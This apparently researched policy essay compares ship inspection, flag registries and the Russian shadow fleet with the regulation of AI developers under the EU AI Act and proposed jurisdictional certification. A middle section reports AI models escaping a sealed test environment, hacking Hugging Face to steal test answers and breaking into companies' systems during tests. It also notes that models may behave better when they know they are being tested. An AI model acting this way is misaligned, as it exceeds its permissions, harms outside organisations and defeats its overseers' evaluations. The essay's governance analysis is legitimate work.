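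Authorities have had better evidence on which ships to board. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) analysed 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2006. The ship's age accounted for 40% of the explained differences in detention, the classification society for 31% and the place of inspection for 17%. All other factors, including the flag, accounted for the remaining 12%. Yet *An econometric analysis of deficiencies noted in port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2007) had found flag to be one of the main influences on the number of faults in the Swedish data. The effects of flag and classification society are hard to separate because the two often go together, since a lenient registry will accept lenient surveyors.

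### Owners who change flag or surveyor

An owner whose ship does badly in inspections can repair it or look for a less strict registry and classification society. Inspections might therefore persuade some owners to make repairs but push some of the worst ships towards the registries that supervise them least.

The risk score makes this less attractive, because a black-listed flag and a poorly rated society both bring more frequent inspections. Societies' records differ widely. From 2023 to 2025 inspectors held the Norwegian-based society DNV responsible for faults behind 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. They held the Bulgarian Register of Shipping responsible for 11 in 273, a rate nearly 30 times as high. An owner who moves from DNV to the Bulgarian register may get an easier survey but will probably face more port inspections.

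China's inspections of Panamanian ships in 2026 show how quickly owners can react. The inspections rose from about 21 a month to 140 in May, according to a US congressional commission's report covered in The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China’s Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships*. The commission said the inspections led more than 80 ships to leave Panama's register in April and another 150 in May. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reported that Chinese owners were the largest group to leave and that they moved ships to the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands.

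China denied singling out Panama and said that Panamanian ships had been involved in collisions with fishing boats. But the inspections increased after the dispute over the canal ports and ended quietly in July after talks between the governments. That timing fits the commission's description, "economic coercion", better than it fits China's explanation. Inspections can evidently make owners change flag within weeks, whether or not safety is the port state's main concern. Under the Paris memorandum, members should not discriminate between flags, but nobody can easily check why an official chose to board one ship and not another.

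### The American inquiry into flags of convenience

The US Federal Maritime Commission has considered putting pressure on flag states themselves. On 21 May 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether foreign governments' registration practices, or the competitive methods of foreign-flagged ships' owners and operators, were creating unfavourable conditions for shipping in American foreign trade (Blank Rome, *The FMC Announces Investigation into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions*, 2025). The Commission wrote of a "race to the bottom" in the inquiry and took comments until 20 August. Louis Sola, then chairman, said the inquiry was also meant to find ways to bring "more uniformity and responsibility" to ship registries (*Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola on FMC Investigation*).

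A year later, in mid-2026, the Commission's new chairman, Laura DiBella, told a House subcommittee that flags of convenience had compromised the safety and reliability of ships in the supply chain. On the Commission's response, she reported only that it was reviewing the comments and working out its next steps (*Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress*). No finding or penalty was publicly known by early December 2026.

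The Commission has power despite the delay. In a separate inquiry into Spain, which had turned away some American ships, it found against the Spanish government. In October 2026 it proposed a fee of $200,000 per voyage on Spanish-flagged ships and limits on some Spanish imports, according to MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026).

A similar fee on Panamanian or Liberian ships would be much more disruptive, because they carry so much more trade. It would also fall on good and bad ships alike, whereas a port inspector can detain only the bad ones. DiBella has also been defending Panama's fleet against Chinese inspections, arguing that it carries a meaningful share of American trade. The Commission would find it awkward to call for protecting those ships while charging them for the flag they fly.

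### What port inspections depend on

Port inspectors can check ships under any flag because merchant ships have to call at ports to earn money. An owner who wants to sell a cargo in Rotterdam must bring the ship there. The Paris MoU warns, however, that some substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, which puts them outside the inspection system. Any counterpart for AI would need a place that developers cannot easily avoid, as ports are for ships.

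Governments had also agreed on most of the standards before they began to inspect ships together. When a Dutch inspector detains a Liberian ship over its fire doors, Liberia has little basis to object to the rule, because it has joined the same convention. If every port had written its own rules on fire doors, owners would have faced conflicting demands and flag states would have had better grounds for complaint. "No more favourable treatment" works for the same reason, since the holdouts are usually a minority resisting a rule that most of the industry already follows.

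Much of what matters for safety is visible on board. In 2025 inspectors in the Paris region recorded 1,609 faults in fire doors and similar openings, 654 dirty engine rooms, and 2,322 failures of safety management. Inspectors can often detect the management failures from the condition of the ship and from what the crew know about their duties. An experienced inspector can learn a good deal in a few hours without understanding every decision made in building the ship.

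Detention works because delay is expensive. If a bulk carrier earns $20,000 a day, five days in port cost its owner $100,000 before any repairs. By the earlier estimate, that is about twenty times what Liberia's government earns from an average ship in a year. A port state can therefore impose a substantial cost without going to court or finding the ship's real owner. Under the Paris memorandum, an owner who contests a detention has to prove it was unjustified.

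Inspections work better when ports cooperate. An inspector in Naples can look up what a colleague found in Antwerp, and a ship banned by one member of the regional inspection agreement cannot unload in another. To join, a state must meet conditions that include having enough trained inspectors and a flag without a recent above-average detention rate, which prevents it from joining just to offer favoured ships an easy port. A country with as much trade as China can put pressure on a flag state by itself, but a small port state that detained ships its neighbours let through would probably lose much of those ships' business.

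## What could do the work of port inspection for AI

The nearest equivalent to a port is the market where a model is sold, because AI developers have to reach customers just as ships have to come to port. A state can require evidence that a model is safe before its citizens may buy access, without having to decide whether Bahraini law, or the law of a state on Bahrain's list, governed the computers that trained it.

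Losing one market usually hurts a developer less than a detention hurts a shipowner. A detained ship earns nothing until it sails, but a model that one country refuses can still earn money in all the others. The refusing state's power therefore depends on its share of the developer's sales. A developer that sells €20 billion of services a year would lose about €11 million a day if it lost a market with a fifth of its sales. Losing a country with 0.5% of its sales would cost it €100 million a year, and it might leave rather than change its model. Small states would have to act together, as small ports do. The 27 members of the European Union already have a common rule.

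### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It applies to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is located. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording. A developer therefore can't escape the Act by forming a subsidiary in a lenient guest state. The effect is similar to "no more favourable treatment" in ports.

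The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). All providers of these models must keep technical documents and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

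The Commission can then act in several ways:

1. **Information.** It can demand documents and answers from the provider.
2. **Evaluation.** It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.
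3. **Measures.** It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of the provider's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring a requested measure and refusing access among the grounds.

On paper, these powers go further than a port inspector's. Asking for a model's weights and source code is a little like asking for a ship's construction drawings as well as inspecting its engine room.

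It is less clear whether the Commission can keep a model out. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the office can ultimately restrict or recall a dangerous model (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, only lets the Commission "request" a restriction. But the July regulation lets it order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement. Scannell therefore seems roughly right about ordinary cases but too pessimistic about emergencies. Even in an emergency, the Commission would depend on the developer to obey, whereas a port can physically stop a ship from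 leaving.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first test of these powers concerns models that attacked other organisations while their developers were testing them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The Next Web reported that the models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Nine days later Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

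OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

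The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8), reproduced in the law database ETO AGORA, exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The attack on Hugging Face did happen in the real world, but the phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape from a laboratory test.

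The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, similarly argues that the exemption ends once a company deploys a system, even internally, but that planning and training still fall outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori described the Act as "product legislation", which is why it matters so much when a model enters the market.

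The Commission also told Soares that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This is easiest to reconcile with the exemption if the model eventually goes on sale. A recital to the Act, published by the Future of Life Institute, says the exemption does not remove the duty to comply when research leads to a product on the market. Once the model was on sale, the Commission could ask how the company had managed risks during training, much as UNCLOS lets a port state prosecute a ship in its port for an illegal discharge on the high seas. The Commission would find it harder to enforce these duties for a model that never goes on sale.

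If a developer trains a model in a data zone in Bahrain, a narrow exemption would let the EU regulate parts of the training run through the later sale of the model. A broad exemption would leave the run to whichever state's law Bahrain recognised.

### What state D can see

In the earlier example, a developer from A trains a model in C through a subsidiary in B, and sells access to it in D. Suppose D has the same powers as the EU and uses them fully.

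| Question | What D can check | What D has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Its answers and actions in D's own tests | That the tests found its most dangerous abilities |
| Is this the model on sale? | The weights on the servers at the time of the inspection | That the developer does not change them afterwards |
| How did the developer train it? | Records, code and any data the developer kept | That the records are complete |
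| Did it escape or cause harm during training? | Incident reports, and complaints from victims | That the developer noticed and reported every incident |
| Does the developer have a stronger model? | Notifications and staff reports | That nobody is hiding one |

D can learn most about the finished model. The state of an engine room is evidence of how the crew runs the ship, but a model's good behaviour in a test reveals much less about how its developer trained it. A model might also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. D could ask for training records from C's data centre, but it would struggle to prove that any were missing. Staff who report problems may be its best source. The European Commission notes that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them. A whistleblower in A can use such a channel even if the computers are in Bahrain.

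D's demand for evidence could conflict with B's law. If C has a decree like Bahrain's, it recognises the exclusive authority of B's courts over the developer's content, and one of those courts might forbid the subsidiary to hand over the weights. The developer would then have to disobey that court or stop selling in D. If D's market is large, the developer would probably disobey the court, because B's main sanction is to dissolve the subsidiary, which the developer can replace.

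D can withhold permission to sell the model and bar its own government from buying it. Fines are less dependable. The EU formula caps them at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with €20 billion of turnover could be fined up to €600 million. But if the provider were the subsidiary in B, with a turnover of only €100 million, the cap would be €15 million. Regulators might succeed in counting the parent's turnover too, but one-ship companies pose the same risk in shipping. An order stopping sales would affect the whole group, however it divided up its companies.

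D could report its findings to B, as a port state reports to a flag state. It should probably tell A too, since A wanted outside tests. This would give A some of the evidence that C's law makes hard for it to get.

### Models that do not need a port

A developer can profit from a model without selling access to it. It might use the model to write software, design drugs or improve its next model, and sell only the results. Customs officials in D could not tell from a drug which model had helped design it. Apollo Research argues that the EU's AI Act may apply when people in the EU use the output of an internal AI system, but regulators would find this difficult to enforce if they did not know the system existed.

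Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk arises with "technological availability", not when the public gets access. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. A control at the point of sale comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. Ship inspections have the same weakness, since a tanker can sink on the way to its first inspection, but a ship has to sail before it can pollute another country's coast.

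Open weights, which anyone can download and run, cause a different problem. The European Commission counts publishing them in the EU as placing a model on the market, even if the developer charges nothing. D can therefore fine a developer that publishes a dangerous model without the required evidence, provided that the developer has business or assets within its reach. A developer with neither can ignore D, and nobody can recall the copies. D could still regulate companies that offer the model as a service from servers in D, because they have premises, customers and bank accounts. Checking every business that runs a private copy would be much harder.

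Scannell doubts that excluding a model would matter if it stayed available on the internet. The objection is serious for open weights but weaker for a paid service. A determined user in D can disguise their location, but a hospital or bank is unlikely to rely on a service it has to reach in secret. A ban that stopped most business customers could still cost a developer enough revenue to make it change its conduct, as OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT after the Italian order suggest.

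### Certifying whole jurisdictions

D could take less on trust if someone had already checked how B and C supervise developers. In 2023 Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. It would set standards for civilian AI, meaning all AI except what states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military use. It would then audit whether each state had suitable rules and enforced them.

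The organisation would not need the power to punish anyone. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, a presentation by co-author Harack (2024), describes two forms of enforcement. In the basic version, each participating country decides whether to restrict trade with states that fail certification. It could restrict imports of goods that uncertified AI helped to produce, and exports of chips. In the strong version, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Enforcement, which normally requires governments to act together, would then happen unless they acted together to avoid it.

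The proposal draws on three international bodies, which put pressure on states in rather different ways.

| Body | What it assesses | Who acts when a state does badly |
|---|---|---|
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether states carry out the shipping conventions they have joined | Port states, mostly by inspecting and detaining individual ships |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether states supervise aviation safety properly | Other states, which may limit or ban that state's airlines |
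| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether states have effective laws against money laundering | Governments and banks, which add checks or refuse business |

The IMO is probably the weakest model for this purpose. Ships can still enter foreign ports after their flag state does badly in an IMO audit, although they may be inspected more often. Aviation is stricter because governments can refuse a foreign airline before it carries any passengers if its home state supervises it poorly. The FATF comes closest to what Trager and colleagues had in mind. It judges whole jurisdictions against non-treaty standards, and its lists matter because banks in the main financial centres act on them. An AI body would need similar backing from the largest markets and the states that control chip supply.

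Certification would have to cover data zones explicitly, because C might have good rules for its own companies and pass an audit while letting B's law govern foreign customers' content. Auditors could prevent this by refusing to certify any host that accepts the law of an uncertified guest state. Bahrain would then have to remove such states from its list or risk losing trade. Refusing certification would be more effective than asking whether a subsidiary has a genuine link with B, because the place where the developer registered the subsidiary would matter less.

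Unlike the 1986 treaty on ship registration, a certification club could start without B or the other states it was meant to influence, as long as it included enough large markets to make exclusion expensive. It might need the United States, however, and a government that opposes AI regulation has little reason to accept outside auditors.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Trager, identified a similar difficulty. They considered an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Two of the main challenges they named were getting states to take part and writing standards quickly enough to keep up with the technology. They also expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very hard, though rivals might still share an interest in safety.

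No government or international organisation had set up a certification scheme of this kind by early December 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November survey of 24 countries, found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. The survey recommended coordinated checks on whether safety commitments were being kept, which implies that such checks had yet to be established. It relied on public information up to the end of August and may have missed secret or informal arrangements, but a certification scheme that nobody knew about could hardly influence trade.

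### Agreeing on rules and being willing to use them

Port inspectors enforce conventions that most flag states have joined, but AI has no agreed safety convention for D to enforce. D can still check whether a developer followed D's rules or kept its own promises. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice, in which they promise to reassess risks after serious incidents and report cyber incidents. But if D refuses a model over a test result that another state considers acceptable, the developer's home state can reasonably ask why D's threshold should decide. Each market might also require different tests, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones, and some developers would stop selling in the smaller markets.

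Regulators may also hesitate because there are few leading models. When inspectors detain a ship, other ships can carry the trade. If D excludes one of the three or four best models, its hospitals, banks and software companies lose a tool that their foreign competitors still have. They may also lose some protection if they use that model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. The developer could offer to delay its release in D, knowing that D's businesses would press the regulator to give way.

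The developer's home government might also retaliate, as the US Federal Maritime Commission has proposed to do against Spanish shipping. An AI regulator that excluded an American model could face similar retaliation, and D might depend on the US government for chips. A group of states could resist more easily than one state alone, but they would need to agree on when a model was too dangerous to sell.

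Staffing may also limit enforcement. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Forty people may be enough to examine a handful of models, but the office also has to supervise many providers and keep up with new releases. Benifei told Soares that the Commission had to give the office more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

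Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and switched to another. Each new model could then start with a clean record, unless the regulator also judged the developer's past conduct. Port authorities deal with this by scoring the management company as well as the ship, and D could likewise test a developer's next model more thoroughly after a serious incident.

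Pandit also suggested restricting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problem. D would probably find this restriction easier to impose than a ban, because customers could keep using the model for other work. Port inspectors make a similar choice when they let a ship sail with minor faults. But D would need a way to check that the restriction worked, even though the servers might still be in C.

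## What the shadow fleet shows about evading inspection

Port inspectors have no power over ships that don't need to enter their ports. Hundreds of tankers carrying Russian oil have operated this way since late 2022. They are part of what officials call the shadow fleet, a group of ageing tankers with opaque ownership that carry sanctioned oil and often change or fake their flags. According to RUSI, North Korea and Iran had already used similar ships for 15 to 20 years, but on a much smaller scale.

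### How tankers got round the price cap

In December 2022 the EU banned seaborne imports of Russian crude, and the G7 countries and the EU capped the price of Russian oil sold elsewhere. The cap only barred Western companies from shipping, insuring or financing cargoes sold above it, so buyers in India and China could go on taking deliveries. FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026) explains that the cap was not intended to stop the trade.

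Sellers who wanted a higher price had to replace those companies. Russia and Iran buy the replacements from much the same suppliers, as an Estonian defence institute found in ICDS's *Two Fleets, One Market* (2026). A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A shell company buys a tanker near the end of its working life.
2. It gets a flag from a lenient registry, certificates from a minor classification society, and insurance from outside the Western market. The insurance may be worthless. RUSI describes a sham Norwegian insurer, Ro Marine, that had no money behind its policies.
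3. The tanker loads at a Russian port and passes through the Danish straits and the English Channel without stopping. Its crew may switch off the tracking signal for part of the voyage.
4. It unloads in a country that has not adopted the cap, or pumps the oil into another ship at sea.

A shadow fleet tanker still has to use ports. Chinese and Indian inspectors can detain it over a broken fire pump, but neither country adopted the price cap on Russian oil, so neither has a reason to enforce it. European inspectors might ask about the cargo and the insurance, but the ship passes Europe without stopping at its ports.

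Countries along the route bear much of the risk. The Caroline Bezengi, built in 2001, ran onto rocks in an Omani marine reserve with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude aboard. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) puts the cost of the cleanup at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud, and no insurer had come forward. The treaty that governments agreed to after the Torrey Canyon spill requires tanker owners to carry insurance to prevent this situation, but it only works if someone checks the policy.

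### How large the fleet is

Nobody has an exact count of the shadow fleet. The table combines sanctions totals from EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*, an estimate from *Shadow Tankers Rise*, data from *Marine vessels* in the Ukrainian government database War & Sanctions, and an IMO figure from Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

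| Number of ships | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 655 | Shadow-fleet ships under British sanctions, December 2026 |
| 677 | Shadow-fleet ships under EU sanctions, December 2026 |
| About 1,000 | Shadow tankers worldwide, including those serving Iran and others |
| 1,488 | Ships that Ukraine links to weapons, stolen farm produce or sanctions evasion, October 2026 |
| 587 | Ships of any type that the IMO lists as falsely flagged, November 2026 |

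The British and EU lists overlap heavily, and they leave out ships that Britain and the EU have not identified or have chosen not to list. The Ukrainian database is much broader because it also covers cargo ships. Estimates of the fleet's share of the world's tankers are also hard to compare. The estimate of 1,000 ships gives a share of 15–20%, while Allianz has estimated about 600 tankers and a share of 17%. The two estimates must use different totals for the world's tankers, perhaps because one leaves out small tankers.

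The fleet now carries most of Russia's oil exports, though estimates of the share differ for similar reasons. France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, puts it at 80%. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) gives 67% for September 2026, but that figure covers only crude oil and ships under sanctions.

### What the registries did

Liberia's registry removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state-owned shipping company, and Gabon's registry quickly accepted them. Gabon had authorised Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, to run its registry in 2018. By 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the fastest-growing registry in the world by tonnage. The company very likely noticed so many old tankers arriving at once, though officials in Libreville may have known less.

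In July 2025 Britain and the EU sanctioned Intershipping, which ran Gabon's ship register, rather than Gabon itself. According to RUSI, they acted because Intershipping was helping Russia to sell its energy. Gabon's register at first seemed to carry on as before. The effect was clearer in Comoros, where Intershipping also ran the register. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, reports that Comoros flagged more and more shadow-fleet ships until June 2025, but that those registrations collapsed within months. The sanctions may not be the only cause, because the Comorian government had also taken back from private operators the power to issue certificates.

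CREA links a similar collapse in Gambia's registrations to the same sanctions. But those registrations peaked in October 2025, three months after the sanctions began, so some ships leaving Comoros may have switched to Gambia's flag first. By June 2026, 41 of the sanctioned ships that Comoros had flagged at its peak were flying the Russian flag, as were 31 of Gambia's.

Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its register since 2019, after diplomatic pressure. CREA finds that Panama has cut its number of sanctioned shadow-fleet ships by almost two-thirds since May 2025. Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs. Panama has a reputation to protect because its register includes thousands of ordinary ships that need to call at European and American ports. A small register that has grown by taking in tankers nobody else wants risks less by keeping them.

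The flag state may not gain much from these ships either. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, yet the government expected the whole register to bring in only NZ$66,000 a year. Most of the profit presumably goes to the register's private operators. A government earning so little could probably be persuaded to give up the business, but its ships can then get another flag within days. In 2024 several registries, including those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, set up a shared database to make this harder, but it had only 13 members at the time of RUSI's report.

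### False flags and boardings

Some owners faked a registration as more registries turned them away. Cameroon, last on the Paris inspection list, told the IMO in June 2026 that two websites were handing out its flag without permission. *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (Irish and Saul, 2026) reports that Cameroon removed 39 ships from its register. Some countries with no international register have found ships claiming their nationality, according to the IMO in *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

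A forged certificate gives a ship no nationality, because the state named on it never agreed to register the ship. The ship is then stateless, so no flag state can object if a foreign warship uses its right to board.

European governments have increasingly used this power. In April 2025 Estonia detained the Kiwala, which was flying Djibouti's flag but, according to Estonia, was not registered there. In June 2026 British marines seized the Smyrtos in the English Channel, and British authorities set out to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. The same month the EU allowed its naval mission in the Mediterranean to stop and detain suspected shadow-fleet ships. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow-fleet tankers in the first eleven months of 2026, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026).

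Boarding a stateless ship does not always stop it. On 1 December 2026 Spanish sailors on an EU mission boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, photographed its papers and confirmed that it had no valid flag, then let it sail on. Article 110 of UNCLOS allows a warship to check a ship's nationality but does not by itself authorise seizing the ship for breaking sanctions (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026). Many lawyers think any state may apply its own laws to a stateless ship, but the state still needs a law that covers the case. Estonia and Britain also had the advantage of acting close to home, where it is easier to take a ship into port.

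The seizures changed how Russia ships its oil. CREA counted 101 shadow-fleet vessels under false flags in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026. By early September, the tracking company Windward had seen no falsely flagged tanker load Russian oil for two months, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). But the IMO's count of false flags across all shipping rose from 529 in April to 587 in November, and Windward found 278 ships linked to Iran using fake identities in the three months to early November (FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026)).

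Many tankers in the Russian trade have moved to Russia's own register, which grew from 280 ships to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) reports that another 86 joined in the following three months. These ships have a real nationality, so a foreign navy generally needs Russia's consent to board them on the high seas. Russian warships have begun to escort some of them. In May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet when the Estonian navy tried to divert a tanker called the Jaguar.

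This shift makes a known government formally responsible for ships that used to be anonymous, which ICDS regards as a gain for the sanctioning states. But that helps only if the government acts or others can hold it liable. When the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in the Mediterranean in March 2026 and drifted for more than a month, Russia sent nobody to salvage it.

About 40 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss further boardings. EU Insider counts 17 states, plus Ukraine and the EU, that signed the resulting statement, while gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) gives a higher number. The statement creates no new legal powers, and European navies are short of ships and sailors.

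### Refusing to recognise a flag

A tanker that Gabon has properly registered is not stateless, and after the Saiga judgment other states seemed able to do little more about it than complain to Gabon. A newer legal argument would let them do more if the flag state is unwilling to control its ships. The trade journal Lloyd's List calls such registries "flags of deceit", meaning that they consciously set out to help the shadow fleet. The argument has three steps:

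1. A flag state's exclusive authority comes with a duty. Its ships may sail freely, and in return other states can expect it to stop those ships from endangering them.
2. A state that deliberately neglects this duty cannot insist that other states, whose coasts and shipping are at risk, respect its exclusive authority.
3. Those states may therefore enforce the rules on board themselves. The registration remains valid and the ship keeps its nationality, but the flag no longer keeps others out.

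The third step is meant to get around the Saiga judgment. On this reading, the tribunal decided only that states cannot challenge a ship's registration on the ground that it lacks a genuine link, and it wrongly treated non-recognition as such a challenge. The drafters removed the words on recognition in 1958, but on this reading that would also prove little. El Salvador had proposed the deletion because it thought the words infringed state sovereignty, and no other delegation commented on them in the final session.

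There are older precedents too. In 1826 Britain ordered its navy to seize armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities could not stop their attacks. In 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag, arguing that a landlocked country could not control or protect ships.

Both precedents concern states that supposedly *could not* control their ships, and the British order even described the Greek authorities as willing. The precedents therefore support the idea that exclusive jurisdiction depends on real control, but not the newer test of whether a state is willing to exercise it. The judgment is also a bigger obstacle than the argument accounts for, because the tribunal rejected both Guinea's challenge to the registration and its refusal to recognise the flag. A later court could treat deliberate neglect differently, but a government that boarded a ship on this basis would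 be taking a considerable legal risk.

It would also be difficult to prove that a state is unwilling. Supporters of the argument agree, and want governments to first report the facts to the flag state and raise them with its senior officials, who may not know what a private operator is doing in their name. A state that wanted to protect the business could reply politely, remove a few ships and carry on. Showing that a ship broke the price cap would not be enough, since Gabon never agreed to enforce it. The case would have to rest on evidence such as missing insurance, unsafe hulls or hidden transfers of oil at sea.

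Powerful states could also abuse such a rule. During their dispute over the canal ports, China might have used it to declare Panama unwilling to control its fleet, and boarded Panamanian ships at sea instead of just inspecting them in port. The rule would also be hard to use against Russia, because the Russian navy might fight back.

### Having the money-laundering watchdog assess registries

To put pressure on registries before they hand out flags, RUSI proposes that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assess ship registries when it evaluates countries. More than 200 jurisdictions already have to freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions over nuclear and other weapons programmes, and refuse them services. RUSI argues that these existing standards cover registries, because a ship is an asset and registration is a service, but that evaluators often overlook registries.

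Evaluators would check whether a registry finds out who really owns a ship, screens the owners against sanctions lists and verifies the insurance. If a private company runs the registry, they would also check whether the flag state and the company's home country both supervise it. Gabon and the Emirates would then both have had to explain how they supervised Intershipping. The regional body for Asia and the Pacific tried something similar in 2024, when it called the Marshall Islands register "well regulated" and told Nauru to urgently review its own.

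A bad rating would have some force because banks would act on it, but the standards cover only UN sanctions, and Russia can veto any proposed against it. RUSI hopes that a registry which checks owners properly because of North Korea will also turn away ships in the Russian trade. This seems likely for careless registries, but one that wanted the Russian business could screen for North Korean names, pass the evaluation and register the tankers anyway. The proposal would also do little about forged flags or ships under the Russian flag.

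### What a shadow developer would need

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that needs neither the markets that regulate models nor the companies that supply them, and that works under the law of a guest state that knowingly shelters it. In the earlier example, B would deliberately protect the developer, knowing that it was training a dangerous model in C.

Such a developer would first need another source of income, such as a government customer, sales in countries with no testing rules, or its own use of the model. An Indian refinery can process Russian crude much as it does other crude, so a discount is enough to attract it. A customer in a lenient country can usually buy a tested model too, and would choose the untested one only if it were cheaper or did something other developers refuse to allow.

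The developer would also need a steady supply of new chips, which it would have to buy from China or smuggle. Chinese companies' shift towards domestic chips has made buying from China more realistic. Even then, training a leading model takes one very large data centre, which is easier to find and put pressure on than a thousand tankers, though training a smaller model would be easier to hide.

C would also have to be able to do without American chips, which makes the present Gulf hosts poor candidates. The engineers, who are much scarcer than tanker crews, would have to be out of A's reach, or A would have to leave them alone.

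Some developers meet one or two of these conditions. A Chinese company that trains on domestic chips and sells mostly at home depends little on Western markets, but it is subject to Chinese law, which includes AI rules. No publicly known developer has both that independence and a guest state chosen for protection. The Russian fleet suggests that the combination might not last. Once foreign registries became unreliable, Russia put the ships under its own flag. Similarly, a government that badly wanted a dangerous model would probably host the developer under its own law and would not need B.

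### Why non-recognition is harder on land

If a shadow developer existed, D might want to use the argument about unwilling flag states against B. At sea, the flag state's authority is often all that stops a foreign navy from boarding a ship, so refusing to recognise it can immediately open the ship to boarding. B's authority in a data centre exists only because C allows it. Even if D refuses to recognise that authority, the building is still on C's territory, and international law forbids D's officials to search it without C's consent.

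For the same reason, no data centre can be stateless. If the developer had forged its certificate of incorporation in B, it would not be a foreign party under a decree like Bahrain's, and C's ordinary law would presumably apply to its content. A customer that loses its guest state only comes back under the law of its host, whereas any navy can board a ship without a flag.

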